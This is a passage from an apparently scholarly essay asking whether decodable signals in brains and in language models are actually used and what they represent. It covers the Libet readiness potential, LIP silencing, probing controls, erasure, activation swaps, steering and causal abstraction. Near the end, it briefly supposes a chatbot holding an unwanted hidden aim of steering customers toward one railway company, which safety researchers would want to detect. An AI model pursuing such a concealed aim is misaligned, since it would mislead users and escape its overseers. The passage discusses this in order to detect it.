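Here I is a constant push towards moving and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, where the push and the leak cancel out. If I is 0.1 and k is 0.5, x settles at 0.2, and a person whose threshold is 0.3 would never move. With noise, x fluctuates around 0.2 and eventually reaches 0.3.

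The model explains why a gradual build-up appears even though nothing in the system is steadily building towards a movement. Libet lined up his recordings by the moment of movement and averaged the seconds before it. In the model, each recording ends with x at the threshold, so the average of x has to climb. The average leaves out any stretch in which x rises almost as far and falls back, because no movement follows it.

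Schurger and colleagues chose the model's push, leak and threshold to match how long their participants waited before moving. With the same values, the model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential up to 150 milliseconds before the movement, with a squared correlation of 0.96. This is a stronger result than if they had fitted the model to the readiness potential directly.

They also tested a new prediction. If activity is always drifting towards and away from the threshold, people should react faster to a cue that comes when the activity is close to it. In a version of the task they call "Libetus interruptus", people sometimes heard an unpredictable click, which was their cue to press the button at once. In the half second before the click, the voltage was significantly more negative (the direction in which the readiness potential grows) on the trials with the fastest reactions than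 on those with the slowest. People could not have been preparing for the click, since they could not predict it, and the researchers excluded the few trials in which someone had been about to move anyway.

Schurger and colleagues use "decision" only for the threshold crossing, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Their participants reported feeling the urge to move an average of 152 milliseconds before moving. If the decision happens that late, awareness does not lag behind it, and Libet's puzzle largely disappears. They caution that they have shown only that the readiness potential could reflect random fluctuations. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues later found, in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, that brain activity became less variable before people acted on their own initiative than before they responded to a signal. The model could reproduce this only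 with the added assumption that its noise decreases before the action, which suggests some consistent preparation.

The model concerns when people move, whereas Soon and colleagues predicted which button people would press. Schurger and colleagues suggest that fluctuations might also help decide between two options, such as reaching for a coffee cup or a muffin. Bode and colleagues think random activity is unlikely to explain signals that appear so many seconds ahead.

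On either view, the participants had an intention well before the predictive activity began. They had agreed to press a button at some point during each trial. That intention was conscious, and it guided what they did while leaving the details open, much as Bratman says plans do. They still had to choose a time and a side, but had no reason to prefer one option to another. Lavazza notes that critics doubt whether we can learn much from such choices about the decisions for which we hold people responsible.

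### The decoder's dictum

Most of these researchers took it for granted that if they could decode a choice from a region, the region represented the choice. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum. It holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows:

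1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity contains information about which condition is present.
2. If a population of neurons encodes something, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
4. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, reads neural activity in roughly the way that other neurons do.
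5. So if a linear classifier can extract the information, the brain can probably use it too, and the activity probably represents it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. The second infers decodability from representation, but the conclusion needs the reverse inference. The first establishes only that the information is present, and it could be present in a useless format. For example, the cells of the retina contain all the information a person's visual system has to work with, but no single step could extract from them whether she is looking at a friend or a stranger. This is why neuroscientists avoid more powerful, nonlinear classifiers and AI researchers keep their probes simple.

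Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. A linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In the primary visual cortex (V1), for example, neurons respond to the orientation of lines, and those that respond to similar orientations sit together in columns. These columns are too narrow for ordinary voxels to resolve, yet classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI scans of V1. Researchers still disagree about why. The voxels may contain slightly uneven mixtures of columns, the map of the visual field in V1 may favour some orientations, or the classifiers may be picking up responses to the edges of the image. So even where researchers agree that a region represents orientation, a successful classifier may be relying on something else.

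Ranking brain regions by decoding accuracy can also reverse their order of importance. Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most neurons in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Later work attributed the difference in accuracy to a direction-related bias in how the early visual areas respond, which V5/MT+ lacks. This doesn't mean that V1 fails to represent motion, since many of its neurons do respond to it.

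A failure to decode is just as hard to interpret. Recordings from single neurons show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent the identity of a face the animal is looking at, but Dubois and colleagues could not decode that identity from fMRI scans of the same areas.

Some of these problems come from the low resolution of brain scanners and would not arise for an artificial network, where researchers can record every activation. But a probe trained on a network, like a classifier trained on brain scans, can pick up any information that predicts a choice, even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers therefore need additional evidence that the network uses the information the probe decodes.

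One could defend the dictum by changing what "represent" means. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, for instance, say that a region explicitly represents a property if a linear combination of its neurons' activity can read out the property. Any property that can be decoded this way is then represented by definition. But finding that a region represents a property would no longer tell us that anything in the brain uses the information, which is what we wanted to know.

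A better defence would be to show that the decoded signal predicts behaviour. Williams and colleagues had people tell shapes apart and decoded the shapes from two parts of the visual system. They could decode the shape from the lateral occipital complex only on trials where people answered correctly, but they could decode it from the other region equally well whether or not people were right. This suggests that only the lateral occipital complex contributed to the answers.

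Ritchie and colleagues treat such results as evidence, but not as sufficient evidence. A region may contain information that the brain doesn't use but that closely tracks information it does use. Similarly, if an office clerk files a copy of every letter before it goes out, an investigator who reads the copies can predict how customers will reply, but burning the copies wouldn't change the replies.

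They propose linking the structure of neural activity to behaviour through a psychological model. In two studies, Ritchie, Carlson and others trained a classifier to sort people's brain responses to pictures into two categories. For each picture, they measured how far the response lay from the boundary between the categories. Theories of perception predict that people find items near a boundary harder to classify, and people did respond more slowly to those pictures. In another study, by Sha and colleagues, people judged how similar various animals and objects were. In brain regions where the similarities between neural patterns matched these judgments, both the patterns and the judgments mainly reflected a gradual scale from inanimate to animate.

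A greedy classifier is a less likely explanation for these findings, because an arbitrary difference between two conditions would be unlikely to also predict reaction times. But a good copy preserves the structure of the original. If the clerk's copies were complete, they would show the same similarities between letters as the posted letters do, and burning them would still change nothing. Ritchie and colleagues themselves say that the results are not enough to establish what the brain represents.

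Careful design can at least rule out some other explanations for a decoded signal. When people decide to press the left button and then press it, a classifier may detect preparation to move the finger instead of the decision. In *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, Esmeyer, Schmidt and Blankenburg (2025) had participants judge which of two lights flickered faster before they knew which button would express the answer. In the 24 people they analysed, classifiers could still decode the judgment from the left dorsal premotor cortex and the left intraparietal sulcus, so the decoded signal could not have been a plan to move a particular finger. This does not show whether the signal contributed to the answer, which researchers can test more directly in monkeys by silencing the neurons.

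### Silencing area LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a region of the monkey brain that corresponds to part of the human intraparietal sulcus. For many years it was the leading candidate for where the brain forms decisions. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots and then looks at one of two targets to report which way they moved. While the monkey watches, the firing rate of many LIP neurons gradually rises or falls, and it changes faster when the motion is clearer. We would expect this pattern from neurons that add up the evidence for one answer.

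Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared LIP with MT, an area that responds to the motion itself. They first measured how closely neurons in each area tracked the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same. A neuron's "choice probability" is how often someone who saw only its firing rates on two trials, one for each choice, could be expected to tell which trial was which. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP neurons predicted the monkey's choice much better.

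The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP, in 21 sessions with two monkeys, reduced it by 3.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Silencing LIP also did not make the monkeys favour one side. Recordings confirmed that the drug had silenced the neurons.

One explanation is that other areas compute the decision and send it to LIP. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* points out that a correlation between a neuron's activity and a choice can come from signals sent back from later stages of processing.

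But LIP does affect some choices. When Katz and colleagues let monkeys freely choose which of two remembered targets to look at, silencing LIP on one side of the brain made them choose targets on the opposite side less often. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, found the same effect, and it was larger when the monkeys chose with their eyes (a 23–36% reduction) than when they chose with a hand (11–12%). If LIP merely directed attention, the two reductions should have been about equal. The difference suggests that LIP contributes mainly to choosing where to look. A state that tracks two kinds of choice can therefore help cause one and make no measurable difference to the other.

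### Deficits that fade

Katz and colleagues recognised that other areas might have taken over when they silenced LIP. They looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. They also placed both targets on the side of the visual field that the silenced area covers, so that the intact hemisphere would be less able to help. Performance still did not clearly suffer.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, nevertheless found a deficit. They mapped the relevant part of LIP in each of four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier studies had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after the first injection, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before.

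In most sessions, the deficit then shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by the 500th. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The fourth monkey received a different treatment at varying doses, which may have hidden any change across sessions.

The neurons had not recovered, as recordings showed they stayed silent throughout. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys took a simple test in which they could reach for a treat on either side. They still strongly favoured the unaffected side, although their performance on the practised task had returned almost to normal. Some other part of the brain must have compensated specifically on the practised task.

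An average over a whole session could easily hide a deficit that lasts a few hundred trials, but averaging alone does not explain why Katz and colleagues found no trend when they looked for one. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections left enough of LIP working that the monkeys compensated faster or were less impaired at first. They also suggest that the motion in the earlier experiment may have been so easy to see that the monkeys had little need to add up evidence over time. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not test either by repeating the earlier experiment with larger injections.

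Brain scans from similar experiments fit the idea of compensation. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a study in which researchers silenced LIP on one side and let monkeys choose between targets. When a monkey chose a target on the affected side despite its bias against that side, several areas in both hemispheres were more active than usual.

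Removing a signal may therefore change nothing either because the signal played no role in the behaviour or because something else took over its role. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to remove enough of the signal, measure the effect immediately, and check whether any deficit fades while the signal is still missing. Testing more than one task also helps, as the monkeys' behaviour with the treats shows.

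Positive results also need careful interpretation. Jeurissen and colleagues cite evidence that silencing one area can impair behaviour by disturbing other areas that depend on it, even if the silenced area does not normally perform the function in question. Their own positive result leaves LIP's role in decisions partly open. The clearest effect was a bias towards one side, as if the monkeys had come to expect the correct answer there, while effects on their ability to judge the stimulus were inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that this is expected after silencing only one hemisphere, since the other LIP also represents the evidence for both answers.

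Even if LIP helps weigh the evidence, the monkey's commitment to an answer may depend on another part of the brain. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a structure deep in the brain that helps control eye movements, while recording from LIP. Activity in LIP built up for longer and reached a higher level before the monkey decided, so the threshold that ended the decision seems to lie downstream of LIP. Someone decoding LIP could have followed the monkey's deliberation closely without knowing when it had made up its mind.

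## What must be added to a probe result before the network can be said to use the signal?

A researcher can run an artificial network repeatedly on the same input, change a single activation and compare the outputs, whereas a neuroscientist who silences a brain area cannot rerun the same decision with the area working. The network researcher can therefore test whether the network uses a signal, instead of inferring this from the fact that the signal can be decoded (the "decoder's dictum"). But both these tests and the probe result they start from can mislead.

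### What the probe learned and what the input gave away

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself and rely little on the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this by giving the probe a second task with meaningless labels. In the real task, the probe uses activations from ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 grammatical labels, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of the same labels, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appears. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise the labels word by word.

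Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because this probe does almost as well on the control task's meaningless labels, its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

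The control score also depends on the activations, because the probe can memorise random labels only if the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The paper's probing method scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective method tested, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same activations than as an absolute measure.

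A control task should also test for the shortcut a probe is likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control. For the Vienna probe, the likely shortcut is the destination. If the model nearly always recommends the train to Vienna and the plane to Lisbon, the probe may have learned only which cities go with which form of transport.

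Even a selective probe may tell us only what the input already gave away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, which is the score that a simple program can reach from surface features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

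Garg tested published probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status from the model's activations with 94–98% accuracy. A program that only counted short strings of text in the conversation reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high scores do not show whether the model represents them.

*What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds a similar condition, that a network has learned a model of something only if an equally simple decoder could not have read that model directly from the input. This condition is easy to fail because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country.

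A network can use information that is obvious in its input. If a user writes "I'm terrified of flying", a simple program can predict the model's recommendation from those words, and the model may well base its answer on them too. Comparing a probe's accuracy with the floor, which is the accuracy such a program reaches from the input alone, shows whether the network has worked something out, but not whether it uses the result.

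### Black and white, mine and yours

A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. The best-known example comes from Othello, a game in which two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs are flipped to that player's colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to predict which moves could legally come next in a game of Othello. Its training data were lists of moves, written as names of squares, with no description of the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes could still read the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

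Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. A linear probe was right about 75% of the time when it sorted squares into black, white and empty, and more than 99% of the time when the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. To convert these labels into colors, a probe has to call a disc black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. No weighted sum can express that rule, but a nonlinear probe can, so the successful nonlinear probes were probably doing the conversion themselves.

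The 75% was also less impressive than it looks, because a program that knows which player placed each disc but never flips any is right about 80% of the time. Garg wrote this program as a floor for comparison, and the linear black-and-white probe scored 74% against it. The probe therefore covered (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.30 of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, meaning it did worse than the floor. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, a linear probe covered 92% of the gap above a similar floor. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and also supports the idea that such networks learn the board.

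Someone looking for an intention faces the same choice of labels. Suppose a model encodes its coming recommendation as "the option the user mentioned first" or "the option the user mentioned second". If half the questions say "by train or by plane" and half say "by plane or by train", a linear probe for "train" may find nothing, even though the recommendation is decodable.

### Information, use and error

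Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the philosophers' requirements for representation into three criteria that researchers can test on a language model:

1. Information. The activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on.
2. Use. The system uses that information to perform its task. The test is to make the information less available, leave other information alone, and see whether the output gets worse in the way one would expect.
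3. Misrepresentation. The activations can be wrong about the property. The test is to find an input on which the system fails, correct the signal, and see whether the output improves.

Removing the signal must change the network's output in the way one would expect if the network used it. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two probabilities closer to 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output has changed, but the experimenter has probably disturbed something other than grammatical number.

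To illustrate the third criterion, Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The model may have misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the signal from "verb" to "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. A network that carried no information about parts of speech could not misclassify the word this way.

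Nobody knows in advance how later layers read the information, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways they might read it. An intervention should therefore raise the uncertainty of every plausible successful probe for the property, while probes for other properties give much the same readings as before. Harding accepts that no experiment can check every probe and every other property, and so treats support for a claim about representation as a matter of degree.

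These criteria fit beliefs better than intentions. Harding's properties belong to the input, so there is a correct label to restore, such as "noun" for "waltzes". A recommendation that the model has not yet made has no such label. If the signal is decoded as "train" and the model then recommends the plane, the signal may have been a mistaken forecast or an intention that the model failed to carry out. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends similar conditions and explicitly restricts them to states that are supposed to fit the world. A signal could pass such tests without our learning whether it is supposed to match what the model will do, as a forecast is, or to bring it about, as an intention is.

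### Erasing a property

The most direct test of use is to erase the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. They trained a linear probe to detect a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, then deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

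Deleting anything from a network can do damage, so "Amnesic Probing" compared the effect of deleting a property with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. It also gave the correct labels for that property back to the model and retrained the output stage. If performance recovered, the loss of the property was enough to explain the damage.

When the word to be predicted was visible in the sentence, BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time. Erasing information about the word's broad part of speech reduced accuracy to 62%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%. Giving the part-of-speech labels back after the erasure raised accuracy to 97%. This is good evidence that BERT's final prediction relied on parts of speech.

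The result for phrase boundaries was different. Probes could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet erasing this information left BERT's accuracy at 94%. When the word was blanked out, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the erasure hurt BERT's performance.

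If performance drops after directions are deleted, we can claim that the later computation needs something in them. How confidently we can say what it needs depends on the controls. Erasing grammatical relations such as "subject of" and "object of" from BERT required deleting 738 of its 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting as many random directions reduced it to 12%, and giving the labels back raised it only to 74%. Elazar and colleagues still conclude that BERT uses these relations. They may be right, but with so much deleted, the experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion.

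If performance doesn't drop, the layers after the erasure probably don't need the property in a form that linear probes can read. Earlier layers may already have used it. Elazar and colleagues suggest this for phrase boundaries, which may remain in later layers after they are no longer needed.

Many researchers delete only one direction, as in the earlier Vienna example. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this is not enough. Suppose a network stores its upcoming recommendation twice, so that h = (y, y), where y is 1 for the train and 0 for the plane. If a probe reads the first number, deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe can no longer recover y, but a newly trained one can read it from the second number. If the later layers read the first number, the network now always recommends the plane, and if they read the second, its recommendations stay the same. Neither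 outcome shows whether the network needs the information, because h still contains it.

Jiang found that this happens in practice. In networks trained on simple tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, new probes trained after the deletion were as accurate as the original ones in every case checked. In one pretrained model, deleting a single direction lowered performance by only 0.02%, but when Jiang deleted enough directions that new linear probes also failed, the model lost almost all its ability to do the task. The small initial drop therefore didn't show that the signal was unused. Training one more probe after a deletion takes little compute and can show whether the signal is still decodable.

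A property can survive linear erasure in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. For example, erasing "black" and "white" from Othello-GPT with linear probes could leave the distinction between "mine" and "yours" largely intact.

Other parts of the network may also compensate for the part removed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive parts of a language model became active when the experimenters removed another part. After researchers silenced area LIP in the monkeys, compensation built up over hundreds of trials. A network's weights stay fixed during this kind of experiment, so any compensation happens within a single run, and repeating the trial will not expose it. Researchers can check for it by recording the later layers with and without the removal. If some part becomes active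 only after the removal, they can remove that part too and see whether the answer changes.

### Swapping activations

Makelov and colleagues illustrate swapping activations with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If replacing one component's activations on the second prompt with those from the first makes the network answer "Paris", the swapped-in activations carried something that matters for recalling where a landmark is.

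A positive result of this kind shows where the relevant information is but doesn't identify it, because the swap transfers everything that differs between the two prompts, including the length of the name, the country and the language. Researchers therefore choose pairs of prompts that differ in as few respects as possible. A negative result may mean that the component is irrelevant or that other parts of the network hold a copy of the same information.

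To isolate a single property, researchers swap only one direction and leave the rest of the activations alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the readings along v for prompts A and B, the altered activations are

new h_B = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Researchers often use an optimiser to search for a direction v that changes the network's output in the predicted way. Makelov and colleagues found that this search can succeed with a direction the network never uses.

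Their argument involves two activations. Suppose the first is 1 on questions where the model recommends the train and −1 where it recommends the plane, but no later layer uses it. The second would push the answer towards the train if it rose, but it is 0 on both kinds of question because the model computes its recommendation elsewhere. The two activations are then (1, 0) on train questions and (−1, 0) on plane questions.

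Now let v point halfway between the two, so that v = (0.71, 0.71). The readings are 0.71 for a train question and −0.71 for a plane question, a difference of about 1.41. Adding 1.41 times v to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second activation has risen from 0 to 1, and the model recommends the train. This doesn't establish that the researcher has found where the recommendation is stored, though it seems to. If she had instead replaced both activations with their values from a train question, she would have got (1, 0), with the second activation still at 0 and the answer unchanged. Her direction's correlation comes from the first activation, which has no effect on the answer, and its effect comes from the second, which is normally inactive.

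Makelov and colleagues also found this in a language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the station. Ben gave the ticket to". Swapping the activity along one direction in a layer that contributes little to the task reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares this with swapping the entire layer, which slightly increased that preference, by 8%.

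Comparing the two swaps is useful but not decisive. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that passed further tests of its role in the computation, yet had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. The suspicious layer may also really contain two signals that normally cancel out, which the swap separates. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but they expect to find such a direction in every layer of this type that lies between two parts communicating the relevant feature. They think it implausible that so many layers contain hidden pairs of opposing signals.

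### Steering and unnatural states

Nanda and colleagues steered Othello-GPT by adding the "mine" direction for a square that held an opponent's disc. They then compared the moves the network predicted with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, errors averaged 0.10 per position, compared with 2.72 without steering. When they made an occupied square look empty instead, the average was 0.02.

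This is much stronger evidence than a shift towards one favoured word. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, often several squares away, and the network's predictions changed to match. A direction that only made certain moves more probable would probably not produce the right set of legal moves across many positions.

Successful steering shows that a signal can control the output, but not how much it normally does. In the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where probes first read the whole board correctly, so the full board comes too late to have produced those moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may work when the board is nearly full, since most empty squares are then legal moves. But steering the board signal still works late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the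 network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

If steering has no effect, the researcher may have steered too weakly, or in a direction that a probe can read but later layers don't use. Stronger steering may put the network in a state it never enters on its own, and its behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a signal's strength by as much as 15.

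Swaps can have the same problem, even though they use natural values. Grant and colleagues imagine activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They also tested three common kinds of intervention, and all three produced activations unlike the natural ones.

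Some of these departures are harmless, because the difference has no effect on later layers. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive, as in the example of the two activations. Which ones matter depends on the claim. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend trains can use any state that has this effect, but someone who claims to show how the model decides needs evidence from states that the model actually enters.

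Checking the size of the altered activations is not enough to tell natural states from misleading ones, because the natural states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the misleading state (0, 1) all have length 1. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that a better detector is hard to build because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases to test the detector against. Grant and colleagues instead train their interventions to stay close to natural activations, which they present as a first step. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate.

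### When any network matches any algorithm

A more ambitious approach, called causal abstraction, is to test a whole hypothesis about how the network solves a task. For the sentences about Anna and Ben, a researcher might propose that the network first records the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. She looks for a part of the activations that corresponds to the order of the names in this algorithm. Then she changes the order in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to those activations, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. If they agree on nearly every test, she says that the network implements the algorithm.

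The mapping does not have to be linear, but its complexity must be limited. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under their assumptions, finding a match is trivial because any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it. A complex enough mapping can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations to values that make the network give that answer.

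They also trained such mappings on language models with random weights. These models could not do the name task, yet they matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of the tests. With linear mappings, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. In another experiment, agreement with one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% even with a nonlinear mapping, apparently because the mapping was too small. Still, the result for random models shows that, as with Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probes, a powerful tool can supply the structure it is supposed to discover. The same remedy helps here, which is to measure how well the procedure scores on a network that cannot have the structure.

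Requiring linear mappings avoids the trivial result but may miss signals that are represented nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation in this causal sense, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear mappings can connect unrelated features so that they imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

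### What fixes the content of a signal

It would be reasonable to say that the network uses the Vienna signal if the signal passed all these tests. A simple probe would read it and clearly outperform a program that looks only at the user's words. After a thorough erasure, new probes would fail, and the model's recommendation would waver between train and plane while its travel advice stayed sensible. Swapping in natural values from another question would change the recommendation, and the effect wouldn't depend on a dormant pathway.

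Even if the network uses the Vienna signal, the signal could be a belief about the user, a forecast of the text or an intention. Showing that a signal is used does rule out some interpretations. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but the map doesn't represent the ink, because no one uses that information to navigate. The three interpretations of the Vienna signal are harder to tell apart this way, because each is relevant to the answer.

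If selection determines a signal's content, as the theories of function discussed earlier propose, we should look at what training rewarded. Harding notes that this is complicated for language models because they go through several stages of training with different objectives, and it is unclear whether what a model picks up from the prompt counts as well. In the first stage, a signal that anticipated the word "train" would have been reinforced because it helped predict other people's text, which favours reading it as a forecast. In a later stage, the same signal might have survived because it led to advice that people rated highly, which favours reading it as something closer to a directive.

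A second approach is to examine how signals relate to one another. A street map represents a city partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Othello-GPT's signals have some structure of this kind. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) shows that the directions for individual squares are related, because the network encodes a square's identity separately from whose disc is on it. The match between signals and board is harder to dismiss as luck when the signals share more of the board's structure.

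Structural correspondences are easy to find, however, as the mappings of Sutter and colleagues show, so the network must also use the shared structure. Williams argues in a 2026 paper in *Mind and Language* that models trained only on text might meet this requirement for things in the real world, but that we would have to rule out more modest interpretations before concluding that they do. For Othello-GPT, one such interpretation is that the signals represent facts about the list of moves rather than the board. The list determines the board, so the same structure fits both.

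*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a contribution to the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, makes a third proposal. It argues that AI systems are artifacts and get their functions from what people design, deploy or use them to do. It calls these "deployment functions". On this view, a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only rewarded predicting text. The function of a component is whatever it does to help the chatbot answer those questions.

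A component can have a function even if its engineers don't know it exists. Ancient Roman concrete withstands seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so on this account the minerals' function was to form the plates. Similarly, a signal that helps a chatbot give good travel advice by tracking the user's fears would represent those fears. If it registered a fear of flying in a user who loves flying, it would misrepresent that user's fears.

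The proposal's main advantage is that it fits researchers' usual goal of explaining how a model does its current job, whatever its training rewarded. The drawback is that what a signal represents depends on who is using the model. If a travel agency uses a model to advise customers and a linguist uses an identical copy to study how travel advice is worded, the same signal could represent a customer's fears in one and a feature of the text in the other.

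The proposal also has trouble with aims that nobody wanted. Suppose a chatbot contains a state that steers customers towards one railway company, though no one designed, deployed or uses the chatbot for that purpose. The state contributes nothing to the chatbot's deployment function, so that function gives the state no content. Yet unwanted aims are what safety researchers want to detect. An account based on training could still assign content to the state, provided that training had favoured it because of the recommendations it produced.

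## When does a decoded truth signal count as a belief?

Belief is easier to test for than intention because researchers can check a decoded truth signal against the facts. If a researcher decodes "true" while the model processes "Paris is in France", she knows the reading is right. This has helped researchers work out in some detail what a signal must do to count as a belief, and find that some candidate signals don't do it.

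### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four conditions that an internal signal in a large language model should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each condition is a matter of degree, and they accept that models may contain nothing that meets them.

Accuracy means that the signal is mostly right about claims the model should know. If a model has beliefs, their truth should help explain why it performs well. The test uses settled questions, such as which country a city is in, because nobody could confidently label "humans have free will" as true or false. But on settled questions, truth coincides with many other properties, so a signal for "most Westerners believe this" or "this is easy to verify online" would also pass.

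Coherence means that the signal's readings are logically consistent. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, "Paris is not in France" should read as false, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A researcher can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but only one of the two claims should read as true. Coherence alone isn't enough to make the signal a belief, because a signal for what is true in some imaginary world would also be coherent.

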